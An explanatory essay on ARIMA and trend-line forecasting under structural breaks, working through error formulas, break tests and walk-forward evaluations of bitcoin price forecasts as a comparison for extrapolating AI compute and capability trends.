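# Do Extrapolations of AI Trends Fail at Structural Breaks, as ARIMA Forecasts of Bitcoin Prices Do?

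## How ARIMA forecasts work and what a structural break does to them

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model forecasts a series of numbers using only its past values, past changes and past forecast errors. Economists have used such models for more than half a century to forecast series such as output, prices and sales, usually without a theory of what drives the numbers. The forecasts are known to be vulnerable to structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process behind a series, such as a jump in its level or a change in its growth rate.

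Azari (2019), in *Bitcoin Price Prediction*, found that ARIMA forecast the price well one day ahead during periods of steady behaviour, but badly over longer spans and across changes of behaviour. People who follow artificial intelligence also extrapolate. They plot the computing power used to train AI models, or the models' test scores, and extend a line drawn through the points. If ARIMA fails on bitcoin because it extrapolates, those lines deserve the same distrust. But the failure might instead come from something peculiar to bitcoin, or from a feature of ARIMA that the lines do not share. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how each kind of forecast works and how it goes wrong.

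### The parts of an ARIMA model

If a quantity doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), its yearly steps keep growing, so the average of past steps underestimates the next one. The base-2 logarithms of the same series are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which rise by 1 with each doubling. Taking logarithms turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. It also puts noise on a common scale, since a 10% fluctuation has the same size at any level. From here on, y_t means the logarithm of the series at time t.

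"Integrated" refers to differencing, which means replacing each value with its change from the previous one, y_t − y_(t−1). Differencing is meant to produce a stationary series, one whose statistical properties (such as its average, its spread and how closely neighbouring values resemble each other) stay the same over time. In *Slides on ARIMA models*, Nau describes ARIMA as the most general class of forecasting models for series that can be made stationary by transformations such as differencing and taking logs. The parameter d is the number of times the series is differenced. With d = 0, the level itself fluctuates around a constant average. With d = 1, the growth rate does, and with d = 2, only the change in the growth rate does.

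Write w_t for the series after d rounds of differencing. The full model is then

w_t = c + φ_1 w_(t−1) + … + φ_p w_(t−p) + ε_t + θ_1 ε_(t−1) + … + θ_q ε_(t−q)

where c is a constant and ε_t is the random shock at time t. The φ terms are the autoregression, and p is their number. If φ_1 is 0.5, a year of growth one unit above normal leads, on average, to a year half a unit above normal, then a quarter, and so on. The θ terms are the moving average, and q is their number. If θ_1 is 0.5, half of this year's surprise carries over into next year and then vanishes.

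Analysts choose p and q by plotting the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, or by having a computer try many combinations. Azari took logs of the bitcoin price, differenced them once and searched over p and q from 0 to 9 and d from 0 to 2. The combination that fitted the past most closely was far from the best at forecasting, which is common with flexible models.

Some of the simplest ARIMA models have their own names. With p = 0, d = 1, q = 0 and no constant, the model gives the naive forecast, which is that the next value will equal the latest one. *ARIMA Models*, a set of online course notes, points out that adding a constant makes it a random walk with drift. The notes also equate ARIMA(0,1,1) with simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which older values count for less.

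### The errors of a random walk with drift

The random walk with drift is the simplest ARIMA model that has a trend, and one can work out its errors by hand. Each value is the last one plus a constant average step μ and a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + ε_t

Suppose the shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Apply the rule h times, starting from the latest observation y_T:

y_(T+h) = y_T + hμ + ε_(T+1) + … + ε_(T+h)

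The forecast horizon h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. Nobody can foresee the shocks, so the best forecast is y_T + hμ. If μ is known exactly, the forecast error is the sum of h independent shocks, which has variance hσ².

In practice the forecaster has to estimate μ, usually as the average of the last m steps. Because the intermediate values cancel, that average is simply (y_T − y_(T−m))/m, the slope between two points. It contains m past shocks divided by m, so its variance is σ²/m. Any mistake in μ repeats at every future step, which multiplies the mistake by h and its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

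error variance = σ²(h + h²/m)

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) derives this result, as does *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which then tests it on the cost histories of 53 technologies. With m = 5, the variance is 1.2σ² one step ahead, 10σ² five steps ahead and 30σ² ten steps ahead. The h and h²/m terms are equal when h = m, so a forecast that looks further ahead than the data reach back is exposed mainly to error in the slope, even if no break occurs.

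The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same short history. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m = 5. They also consider a model in which shocks spill over from one year into the next, a version of ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant. If the spillover is positive, errors at long horizons are larger still.

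Differencing twice makes matters much worse at long range. In the simplest model with d = 2, the growth rate itself follows a random walk, and the forecast extends the latest step indefinitely. A shock in the first forecast year then alters every later step, so it counts h times over in the final value. A shock in the second year counts h − 1 times, and so on down to one. The variance is

σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

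which grows roughly as h³/3. Ten steps ahead it comes to 385σ², against 10σ² for a random walk whose drift the forecaster knows. (The σ² here belongs to shocks in the growth rate, which may be much smaller than shocks in the level.)

### Fixed trend lines

Most AI trend charts use a fixed trend line instead of ARIMA. The analyst fits a straight line to the whole history, usually on a log scale, and extends it. Farmer and Lafond note that analysts have traditionally done the same for Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This kind of regression suits AI data because it can handle irregular dates, while ARIMA needs observations at regular intervals. Several leading AI models may come out in one month and then none for a few months, and a whole chart may hold only a dozen or two of them.

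The equation of such a line is

y_t = a + bt + u_t

and it looks almost the same as the random walk with drift. The difference is in what happens to a shock. In the random walk a good year raises the starting point of every later year. Around a fixed trend line a good year is a passing deviation, and next year's forecast goes back to the old line. Anyone who extends a fixed line is betting that the series will return to it.

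The two models have very different error formulas. For a line through T points, Clements and Hendry give an error variance of about

σ_u²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

where σ_u² is the variance of the deviations around the line. With twenty points, this grows by only a third between horizons of one step and ten steps. The error variance of a random walk whose drift comes from twenty steps grows fourteenfold over the same range.

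Each formula is useful only for its own kind of series, and it is seldom possible to tell which kind a short series is, so it matters how much using the wrong model worsens the forecast. Clements and Hendry derived the errors of each model on data from the other. For twenty points, their formulas give the following ratios, where 1 would mean that the wrong model forecasts as well as the right one.

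| Steps ahead | Mean squared error of a fixed trend line on random-walk data, relative to the random walk | Mean squared error of a random walk on fixed-trend data, relative to the fixed trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

At short range, wrongly using the fixed line increases forecast error more than wrongly using the random walk, because the fixed line's forecast starts from a point on the line, which may be far from the series' latest value. Further out, the starting point matters less, and wrongly using the random walk increases the error slightly more.

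The worse problem with the fixed line is that it gives forecasters false confidence. In one simulation, Clements and Hendry generated random walks of 100 points, with average growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted straight lines to them. The standard formula put the uncertainty of the growth rate at about a twelfth of its true size. When they instead fitted random walks to data from a fixed trend, the formula overstated the uncertainty about tenfold. A narrow band around a trend line is therefore weak evidence that the trend is well known, unless there is reason to think that deviations from it fade.

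### A jump in level and a change of slope

All of these formulas assume that the process stays the same, and breaks violate that assumption in different ways. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, distinguishes breaks in the mean, the variance and the relationships between variables. A break in the variance doesn't necessarily change the central forecast, but it makes the error bands wrong. The breaks that matter most for a growing series are a jump in level, after which growth continues at the old pace, and a change of slope, after which growth continues at a new pace.

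An invented series shows the difference. It doubles every year and reaches 32 in year 5. In one version, it then doubles one extra time and returns to its old pace. In the other, it starts doubling twice a year.

| Year | Old trend | After a jump in level | After a change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 2,048 |

After the jump in level, the old trend stays too low by a factor of 2. After the change of slope, it is off by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 8 after three. On a log scale, the first error is constant and the second grows in a straight line, so a long-range forecast can remain tolerably accurate after a jump in level but be badly wrong after a change of slope.

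In year 6, however, both versions stand at 128, so nobody could use the numbers alone to tell them apart. The year 6 figure could also be a fluke or a measurement error, in which case year 7 will come in at 128 too, back on the old line. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) makes the general point that a break with only one observation after it looks exactly like a measurement error, even though the two call for opposite responses.

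### Why differenced models recover

A forecast made in year 5 fails in both versions, whichever model produced it, because nothing in the data up to then indicated a break. The models differ in the forecasts they make later.

Castle and colleagues explain why some models keep failing after a structural break. If a model contains a long-run average and that average shifts, its forecasts will be biased in the same direction until the forecaster updates the estimate of the average. Even a model that was exactly right before the break can fail this way, because its built-in correction pulls every forecast back towards the old equilibrium. Other faults, such as leaving out a relevant variable, do much less harm as long as the averages don't change.

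A fixed trend line is an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose nineteen yearly points follow a perfect doubling trend and the twentieth has one extra doubling. A line refitted to all twenty points still forecasts the next year too low by a factor of 1.7, because nineteen of them are at the old level. If the line is refitted four years later, with five points at the new level, its forecast is too low by a factor of 1.2. The random walk with drift starts from the twentieth point. Its only error comes from the jump, which slightly inflates the average step and makes the forecast 4% too high. Clements and Hendry therefore regard the model in differences as more robust when breaks occur, provided the forecaster keeps moving the starting point forward.

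Differencing once corrects for a shift in the level but not for a change in the slope. Suppose the pace changes from one doubling a year to two, and the forecaster averages the last five annual steps. One year after the change, the estimated pace is 1.2 doublings a year. The forecast for the following year is too low by a factor of 1.7, and the forecast for three years ahead by a factor of more than 5. The estimate reaches two doublings a year only when all five steps come from after the change. A model with d = 2 adjusts after a single step because it uses the latest step as the new pace, even if that step was just noise.

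That sensitivity to noise comes with robustness to breaks. Castle and colleagues compare the trade-off to insurance, since the forecaster accepts larger errors in quiet times to avoid being persistently wrong after a break. They tested robust forecasts on UK growth during the recession that began in 2008, fitting models to data from 1958 to 2007 and then forecasting annual growth one quarter ahead until mid-2011. An ordinary autoregression had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points and was too optimistic by 1.13 points on average. Adding the model's latest error to its next forecast, which amounts to a form of differencing, reduced the typical error to 0.98 points and the average bias to 0.10. The naive forecast also removed nearly all of the bias, but its typical error was 1.61 points, hardly better than the plain autoregression's.

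For UK unemployment over 2009–2014, a series with no evident shift, the same adjustment raised the best model's typical error from 0.79 to 1.13 percentage points. So a differenced model forecasts better when the level of the series has shifted, but not in general.

### How much of the past to use

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding the data from before a change of slope is often a mistake. The older data bias the estimate towards the old regime, but they also reduce its variance. If the break was small, the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

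For the drift of a random walk the trade-off fits on one line. Let the window contain v_1 steps from before the break and v_2 from after it, v in all, and let δ be the change in pace. The expected squared error of the estimated pace is

δ²(v_1/v)² + σ²/v

Suppose yearly steps vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and only two steps have been observed since the break. Estimating the new pace from those two alone gives a typical error of 0.35 doublings a year. Adding four steps from before the break lowers the error to 0.29 if the pace changed by 0.3 doublings a year, but raises it to 0.70 if the pace changed by a full doubling a year. In the second case, the forecaster should drop the older steps.

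Pesaran and Timmermann prove the corresponding results for regressions under simplifying assumptions. Data from before the break help more when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the series was less noisy before it than after. Because forecasters rarely know the size or date of the break, Pesaran and Timmermann also propose averaging the forecasts from windows of many lengths. They advise a minimum window of two or three observations per parameter. Hansen reads their simulations as showing that the more elaborate procedures gain little over splitting the sample at the estimated break, and he tells students that there is no good theory of forecasting after breaks.

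### Finding a break

Any rule about windows presupposes that someone has noticed the break. The oldest test, the Chow test, applies when the analyst has a particular date in mind. Fit one line to the whole series and call the sum of its squared errors S_0. Then fit separate lines before and after the date, and call their combined sum S_1. With n observations and k parameters per line, the test statistic is

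F = [(S_0 − S_1)/k] / [S_1/(n − 2k)]

A large F means that two lines fit better than one by more than chance would readily explain.

Usually the analyst does not know the date of the break and picks it by looking at the chart. This invalidates the test, because the most suspicious date in any noisy series will look like a break. Analysts now compute the statistic for every candidate date and compare the largest value with a much higher threshold. *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural-Change Models* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to several breaks, with an algorithm that finds the best set of dates without trying every combination.

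More breaks always fit better, so something has to limit their number. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here S is the sum of squared errors, k now counts all the parameters, and the analyst picks the version with the lowest BIC. One change of slope adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the change. To lower the BIC, the break must cut S by 9% with 100 observations, 26% with 20, and 41% with 8.

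With few data, breaks are therefore detected late. Suppose the pace of the series whose steps vary by 0.5 doublings rises from 1 doubling a year to 1.3. Even an analyst who knew the old pace and the exact date of the change would need twelve yearly steps before the new average stood two standard errors above the old one. Estimates close to either end of a series are also unreliable, so the usual tests exclude the first and last 15% of the observations as candidate dates. With twenty yearly points, the most recent break they can find is three years back. Hansen remarks that the end of the sample is the critical period for forecasting, and that the tests have little power there. A special end-of-sample test exists, but it too is limited to the few observations made since the break.

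In small samples, tests can also detect breaks that didn't happen. Hansen gives the example of an equation for US output growth, using quarterly data since 1960. According to the standard tables, the probability of a test statistic this large without a break was 0.8%. A simulation fitted to the same data gave a probability of 10.6%, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

US productivity in the 1990s shows how long it can take to detect a structural break. Many economists now date a rise in its growth rate to about 1995. But according to van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, ordinary tests still attributed the improvement to the business cycle as late as 1998, and it became statistically significant only at the end of the decade. Professional forecasters' estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999, then rose sharply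 in 2000. Later revisions to the data added to the uncertainty. Van Norden reports that Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied newer methods to data up to April 2001, when the new trend was about five years old, and found significant evidence of a shift in the mid-1990s.

### Keeping score

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, so the better test is to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. The usual summary of the errors is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones. When the series is in base-2 logs, an RMSE of 1 means forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.

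An RMSE has to be compared with something, and the standard benchmark is the naive forecast. This forecast takes no skill, so a method that cannot beat it adds nothing. On a steadily growing series, the naive forecast is easy to beat because it always predicts zero growth, so the random walk with drift is a fairer benchmark.

Forecasters measure a model's errors with a walk-forward test. They fit the model only on data up to some date, score it on what came later, move the date forward and repeat. Farmer and Lafond call this hindcasting and stress that it copies what a real forecaster would have had to do. In arguments about breaks, it also guards against fitting a line with a bend after the bend has become obvious, then treating the close fit as evidence that the line would have predicted the data.

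The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether one method beat another by more than luck. It takes the difference between the two methods' losses (usually their squared errors) on each forecast, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error. If the methods were equally good, a result above about 2 or below about -2 would be surprising. The standard error is hard to estimate because forecasts that look a year ahead from neighbouring months share eleven months of shocks. Their errors therefore tend to be similar, and there are far fewer independent trials than forecasts. In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) use a standard correction for this, due to Newey and West, in a walk-forward test on bitcoin in which the naive forecast did best one to three months ahead. Their test has eleven starting dates, one a year from 2014 to 2024, and most AI series are too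 short to allow that many.

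## Bitcoin prices, 2010 to 2026

Azari reached a mixed verdict on ARIMA using daily closing prices for the three years from September 2015. In that time bitcoin rose from a few hundred dollars to about $18,000, then lost much of the gain. Azari fitted each candidate model to all three years, then tested it at 50 random points in the series by forecasting the next day's price from the last few days' prices. With two days of prices as input, the best model had an average squared error of 118,000. When the test dates came only from the first half of the period, before most of the boom, the average squared error was 167.

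### Errors in dollars

Azari measured the errors in dollars, so a 700-fold gap in squared error doesn't necessarily mean the model broke down. Taking square roots gives typical misses of $344 and $13. A forecast that is 3% off misses by $15 when the price is $500 and by $450 when it is $15,000, which makes the squared error 900 times as large. The rise in price could therefore produce a huge gap even if the model were just as accurate in percentage terms. The model probably did become less accurate, since bitcoin's daily swings also grew in percentage terms around the 2017 peak, but dollar errors can't show by how much.

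Both figures also come from the same model, ARIMA(1,1,0), which had the lowest error in each test with two days of input. Azari estimated its coefficients on all three years both times, so the comparison can't show how a model fitted in one regime performs in another. To show that, Azari would have had to fit a model to the calm half alone and then test it on 2017. Azari also tested the model on data used to fit it and chose the order with the lowest test error, which makes the errors look smaller than a real forecaster's would have been.

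Azari also warns of large errors in long-term forecasts, but tabulates errors only for forecasts one day ahead. The paper includes no naive forecast for comparison, so it is unclear whether an RMSE of $344 is poor or about as good as anyone could have managed at the time.

When Azari lengthened the input from two days to nine, the average squared error fell from 118,000 to 16,000. This may be due more to which dates were drawn than to the extra week of history, which would help that much only if bitcoin were very predictable. With 50 positions spread over about 1,100 days, the average depends heavily on how many fall in the weeks around the peak.

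### ARIMA against today's price

Puoti, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability*, made the comparison that Azari left out. They trained twelve forecasting methods on bitcoin prices up to July 2023 and tested them on the next 180 days, adding one day of data at a time. One method was automatic ARIMA, in which software tries many orders and keeps the one that scores best on past data. Its average error was 1.296% one day ahead, 3.619% seven days ahead and 11.307% thirty days ahead.

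A baseline that repeats the latest price had the same three errors, to the last decimal, whether the training data covered three years, one year or six months. The software had almost certainly chosen ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant, which is the naive forecast, because it found no pattern in past price changes worth using.

More elaborate methods did worse. Prophet, which fits a trend and seasonal patterns to past prices, missed by 10% one day ahead when trained on three years of data. Puoti and colleagues attribute this to bitcoin's lack of regular seasonal patterns. Another likely reason is that Prophet's forecasts, like a fixed trend line, don't start from the latest price. Two of the neural networks had errors of about 99%, forecasting prices close to zero, probably because Puoti and colleagues fed in raw prices and such networks usually need rescaled inputs.

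The test covers a single 180-day period, which contains only six separate 30-day spans, so the 30-day result is much less reliable than the one-day result.

*Bitcoin Forecasting with Classical Time Series Models on Prices and Volatility* (Kareem and Aue, 2025) is more favourable, concluding that classical models can give valuable short-run forecasts. Kareem and Aue fitted ARIMA(1,1,1) to the first 90% of a daily series ending in February 2020, leaving out days when bitcoin cost less than $100, and tested it on the last 10%. The forecasts of the log price had an RMSE of 0.163, or about 18% in price. A version with a weekly seasonal component did worse, with an RMSE of 0.323.

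They don't report the error of a naive forecast either, but their model of bitcoin's volatility gives a rough idea of it. The model implies a typical daily move of about 3.7%, which is also the typical error of forecasting that tomorrow's price will equal today's. If the ARIMA forecasts looked one day ahead, their 18% error was more than four times as large. If they looked further ahead (the paper is unclear on this), the 18% is weak evidence of short-run accuracy.

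Such a model's forecasts differ little from the naive forecast. Kareem and Aue estimated a moving-average coefficient of 0.41 and an autoregressive coefficient of −0.12, which sum to 0.29. If the price jumps by an unexpected 5% after a quiet spell, the model forecasts a change of 0.29 × 5%, or about 1.5%, for the next day, −0.2% for the day after, and practically zero from then on. The forecast for a month ahead is therefore today's price plus 1.3%, at a time when a typical monthly move was around 20%.

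*Bitcoin Price Prediction: Peer-Reviewed Evidence and Social Media Discourse* (Baquero, 2026) surveys the wider literature and discusses 23 papers in detail. Baquero found no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat the naive forecast one to six months ahead across several market regimes. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts of 30 days or less. For longer forecasts, the survey relies on a preprint by Baquero and Tinoco. They tried to improve on the naive forecast with corrections tuned to earlier data, but the tuning resulted in a correction of zero in all five separate test periods between 2016 and 2026.

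The survey also helps explain why so many papers report success. Most use a single split between training and test data, and many never compare their model with the naive forecast. Baquero's survey cites social media posts that advertise price models with 95–99% accuracy. By that measure, the naive forecast in Puoti and colleagues' test was 98.7% accurate one day ahead.

### Why past prices are a poor guide to a traded price

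If past bitcoin prices reliably pointed to a 5% rise tomorrow, traders would buy today to sell at the higher price, and their buying would push up today's price until most of the expected gain was gone. The rest of tomorrow's change is mostly a response to news, which nobody can predict from past prices. Economists call this weak-form market efficiency, and it implies that a series can be hard to forecast because people are trying to forecast it.

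The same thing happens with currencies. In 1983 Meese and Rogoff found that a random walk predicted exchange rates better than economic models did over one to twelve months. The models did worse even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of their explanatory variables, which no real forecaster would have had.

Puoti and colleagues looked for the same property in bitcoin by comparing its price with several kinds of artificial noise. They measured how often each possible ordering of neighbouring values occurred and how the size of the fluctuations varied with their frequency. On both measures, bitcoin most resembled Brownian noise, which a random walk produces. If a price follows a pure random walk without drift, no method can beat the naive forecast on average.

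Efficiency doesn't rule out growth. Investors may well demand a return for holding something so risky, and bitcoin has risen enormously. But growth is hard to exploit at short range. In Kareem and Aue's data the log price rose by 0.18% a day on average, against typical daily moves of 3.7%. Average growth accumulates in proportion to the number of days, while random moves accumulate only in proportion to its square root:

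0.18% × h = 3.7% × √h when h ≈ 400

The expected growth therefore takes over a year to become as large as a typical random move. For forecasts thirty days ahead, knowing the average growth exactly would make the RMSE only about 4% lower than that of the naive forecast.

Markets are not perfectly efficient, and the bitcoin market may be less efficient than most. Segnon and Bekiros (2019), in *Forecasting Volatility in Cryptocurrency Markets*, found some correlation between successive returns from 2013 to 2018 and concluded that the bitcoin market was less efficient than the stock or currency markets. Baquero's survey describes a study by Gradojevic and colleagues in which a machine-learning method using technical indicators beat the random walk at daily frequency, though not at hourly frequency. Better forecasts are not necessarily profitable. Arain and Snudden tested twelve predictors of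 daily bitcoin returns and found that only two produced significant trading profits, and only during large price swings.

### Forecasts up to two years ahead

The most comprehensive test of longer-range forecasts is a walk-forward test by Baquero and Menezes. They used daily prices from August 2010 to March 2026 and made forecasts from each of eleven yearly starting dates, with ten models and six horizons between one month and two years. The table gives the RMSE of five of the models in base-10 logs, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

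| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 0.087 (1.2) | 0.265 (1.8) | 0.510 (3.2) | 0.675 (4.7) |
| Random walk with drift | 0.111 (1.3) | 0.386 (2.4) | 0.737 (5.5) | 1.162 (15) |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.120 (1.3) | 0.511 (3.2) | 1.057 (11) | 2.366 (232) |
| Power law | 0.367 (2.3) | 0.298 (2.0) | 0.375 (2.4) | 0.349 (2.2) |
| Three-wave model | 0.281 (1.9) | 0.454 (2.8) | 0.762 (5.8) | 0.805 (6.4) |

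One month ahead, automatic ARIMA's RMSE was 38% larger than the naive forecast's. Two years ahead, ARIMA's forecasts were useless, typically off by a factor of about 230. If the actual price were $50,000, a forecast that far off would be about $215 or $11.6 million.

The power law, a curve with two parameters, was the worst of these five models at one month and the best at twelve and twenty-four months. Its error hardly changed with the forecast horizon.

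With only eleven forecasts at each horizon, luck could account for some of these gaps. On the Diebold–Mariano test, the power law's advantage over automatic ARIMA was highly significant from twelve months on (p < 0.001), and its advantage over random walk with drift was also significant. Against the naive forecast, which repeats today's price, the p-value was 0.20 at twelve months and 0.08 at twenty-four. Baquero and Menezes therefore have good evidence that ARIMA forecasts poorly at long range, but only suggestive evidence that the power law beats the naive forecast.

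### Extending the latest growth rate

ARIMA did so badly mainly because of double differencing. Baquero and Menezes report that the software chose d = 2 at nine of the eleven dates, but the orders they list show it at only eight. With d = 2, the model extends a recent estimate of the daily growth rate indefinitely. If the software also includes a constant, the growth rate rises or falls by a fixed amount each day, and the error grows with the square of the forecast horizon.

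Two years is 730 daily steps, so a small mistake in the growth rate becomes enormous. A mistake of 0.75% a day compounds to

1.0075^730 ≈ 234

which is about the size of ARIMA's typical error. Such mistakes are easy to make. If daily moves are typically 3.7%, an average over 24 days will be off by about 0.75% through noise alone. A forecaster who extends the last few weeks of growth for two years can thus be wrong by a factor of more than 200 even if the underlying process never changes.

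The selection rule did nothing to prevent this. Baquero and Menezes' software compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which works like the BIC but penalises extra parameters less heavily. An ARIMA model fits daily prices closely if it predicts them accurately one day ahead. Two models can be almost equally accurate over a day but give very different forecasts for two years ahead, because one extends the latest growth rate and the other doesn't.

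Other evidence suggests that a single difference was enough. *Modelling Long Memory Volatility in the Bitcoin Market* (Bouri, Gil-Alana et al., 2019) estimated how many times the log price needs to be differenced, allowing fractions. On two daily series covering 2010 to 2016, the estimates ranged from about 0.98 to 1.33, depending on the method, so they don't support differencing twice. A value of 1 means that shocks to the price are permanent but shocks to its growth rate are not.

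The other methods that extrapolate recent growth failed in a similar way. Baquero and Menezes also tried exponential smoothing with a trend and a model in which the level and slope both drift at random. The two models' RMSEs at two years were 1.881 and 1.926, or factors of 76 and 84. ARIMA with a single difference would have avoided the worst of this failure.

### A power law and a three-wave model

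The power law makes the price proportional to a power of bitcoin's age:

log₁₀ P = α log₁₀ t + c

where t is the number of days since 3 January 2009, when the first block of bitcoin's ledger appeared. Baquero and Menezes estimated α at 5.64 on the full data, so the price rises about 50-fold each time bitcoin's age doubles. This is a fixed trend line, but with a log scale for time as well as for price. The price has typically been within a factor of 2 of the line. An ordinary exponential trend, which is straight when only the price is on a log scale, fits much worse, with typical deviations of a factor of 3.4.

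Under the power law, growth slows as bitcoin ages. From year 5 to year 6, the price rises by a factor of (6/5)^5.64, or 2.8. From year 15 to year 16, it rises by a factor of only (16/15)^5.64, or 1.4. A forecaster using the curve therefore expects a slowdown even if recent growth has been fast.

The other reason the power law succeeds at long range is that deviations from its line fade over time. Baquero and Menezes estimated that 99.8% of a deviation remains from one day to the next, which leaves 94% after a month, 48% after a year and 23% after two years. The power law ignores the latest price, which makes its forecasts much worse a month ahead, when nearly all of today's deviation will remain. Two years ahead, most of it will have faded, and the naive forecast loses accuracy by treating it as permanent.

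This seems to conflict with the finding by Bouri and colleagues that shocks are permanent. But they measured deviations from an exponential trend, on data ending in 2015 and 2016, and a price whose growth is slowing will drift away from such a trend and not come back. With only about sixteen years of prices, it's also very hard to distinguish a deviation that halves in a year from a permanent one.

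#### Whether the power law is a law

Some proponents consider the power law a real regularity of bitcoin's growth. Santostasi and Perrenod, for example, derive the exponent from how the number of users grows and how a network's value depends on its size. Baquero and Menezes object that the exponent depends on the date from which one counts time. Moving that date back by 1,000 days raises the exponent from about 5.6 to 8.1, and moving it back by 5,000 days raises the exponent to 16.5.

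The objection is weaker than it looks, because measuring a true power law from the wrong origin would also give the wrong exponent. Of the origins that Baquero and Menezes tried, the date of the first block gave the best fit, as a proponent of the power law would expect.

Baquero and Menezes's other argument is more convincing. Santostasi and Perrenod had used four tests of whether multiplying time by a given factor always multiplies the price by the same factor. Baquero and Menezes ran these tests on real prices and on an artificial series made of three S-shaped waves, and the artificial series passed all four. The tests confirm that bitcoin's price has had a stable average slope on log-log axes, which may be enough for forecasting, but they don't confirm that a power law produced that slope.

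The three-wave model is the sum of three S-curves, each of which rises and then levels off. It has ten parameters and fits the full history better than any other model tested. Prices typically deviate from it by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.0 for the power law. Its steepest points are in February 2011, March 2013 and February 2018.

Baquero and Menezes think the waves are at least partly real. They refitted the model at 41 quarterly dates and found that two of the waves kept nearly the same height throughout. In simulations of a power law with persistent noise, only 3 of 200 series had two waves that stable. The result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing seven series.

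The model's forecasts, though, were less accurate than repeating the current price. The model has only three waves, so its forecast goes flat once the third levels off, and is far too low if another boom comes. While a wave is still under way, the data also aren't enough to determine where it will end. In the quarterly refits, the estimated midpoint of the first wave varied by only about 19 days, but that of the third varied by 505 days.

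A close fit was weak evidence even about the past. Baquero and Menezes simulated a pure power law with persistent noise and fitted both models to it. The three-wave model won on the AIC by a larger margin than it had on real bitcoin prices, although the simulated series contained no waves. The most flexible model in the forecasting test, a ninth-degree polynomial with ten parameters, is an extreme example of the same problem. Its RMSE two years ahead was 6,773 in base-10 logs, which is an error factor with more than six thousand digits.

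The power law avoids this problem because it does not predict when booms will occur. It runs through the middle of them, so it is wrong by a factor of about 2 much of the time but rarely by much more. This works only while booms keep coming at a slowing pace, and Baquero and Menezes make their long-range forecast conditional on continued growth in bitcoin's adoption. Large swings around the curve are likely in any case. Belov (2026) reports in *Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle* that bitcoin stood 53% below its record on 2 December 2026, so a naive forecast made at the record would by then have been too high by a factor of 2.1.

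The power law's score also benefits from some hindsight. A walk-forward test fits the parameters only to past data, but later data could still influence the choice of curve. Baquero's survey traces the idea to posts by Santostasi on Reddit, and the explicit power law in time to a post from September 2018. Five of the eleven forecasts start before that date, when a real forecaster would have had little reason to pick this curve over many others. The forecasts from 2019 on are a fairer test, but there are only six of them.

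### How much the breaks explain

Researchers have found many structural breaks in bitcoin prices, and these breaks would affect a forecast in different ways. Bouri and colleagues looked for changes in the level and slope of the log price up to December 2015. They found five, the most their procedure allowed, in May 2011, March 2012, January 2013, November 2013 and January 2015. In prices from a single exchange they found four, and the latest two were within four days of breaks in the first series.

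Such dates are uncertain, because a random walk can look like a sequence of trends. Baquero and Menezes tested the power law for a break at six dates between 2013 and 2023 and found one at every date. They also ran the tests on 100 simulated series that followed an unbroken power law with persistent noise, and found at least as many breaks in more than half of them. The tests therefore can't establish that the price's behaviour changed at any of the six dates, though it may well have changed at some.

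There is better evidence for breaks in volatility. *Bayesian change point analysis of Bitcoin returns* (Thies and Molnár, 2018) found very frequent breaks in both average returns and volatility. Segnon and Bekiros date three breaks in volatility, to 15 April 2014, 24 November 2017 and 22 February 2018. The last two fall on either side of the price peak of 18 December 2017, where Azari's errors were largest. Higher volatility makes every forecast less accurate, including the naive one. Much of what Azari saw as ARIMA failing in a new regime was probably the effect of higher volatility, magnified by measuring the errors in dollars.

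Bitcoin's relation to US shares has also changed. *Crypto Is Coming of Age* (Drexler, Guettler and Sun, 2026) estimates that bitcoin had almost no tendency to move with the Dow Jones index before December 2020, and has since moved by about 1.3% on days when the index moves by 1%. The 95% range for the date of this change runs from August 2020 to September 2021. The change matters for forecasts of bitcoin based on share prices, but an ARIMA model of bitcoin alone has no coefficient for shares, so the change can affect it only by altering the size or pattern of the shocks.

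The gradual slowdown in bitcoin's growth may be the break that hurt long-range forecasts most. If the growth rate had been constant and daily moves had always been about 3.7%, the random walk with drift would have had an RMSE two years ahead of about 0.55 for forecasts made in January 2014, falling to 0.46 by January 2024 as the history lengthened. Its actual RMSE was 1.162. Larger swings in the early years would explain some of the excess, since they make the drift harder to estimate.

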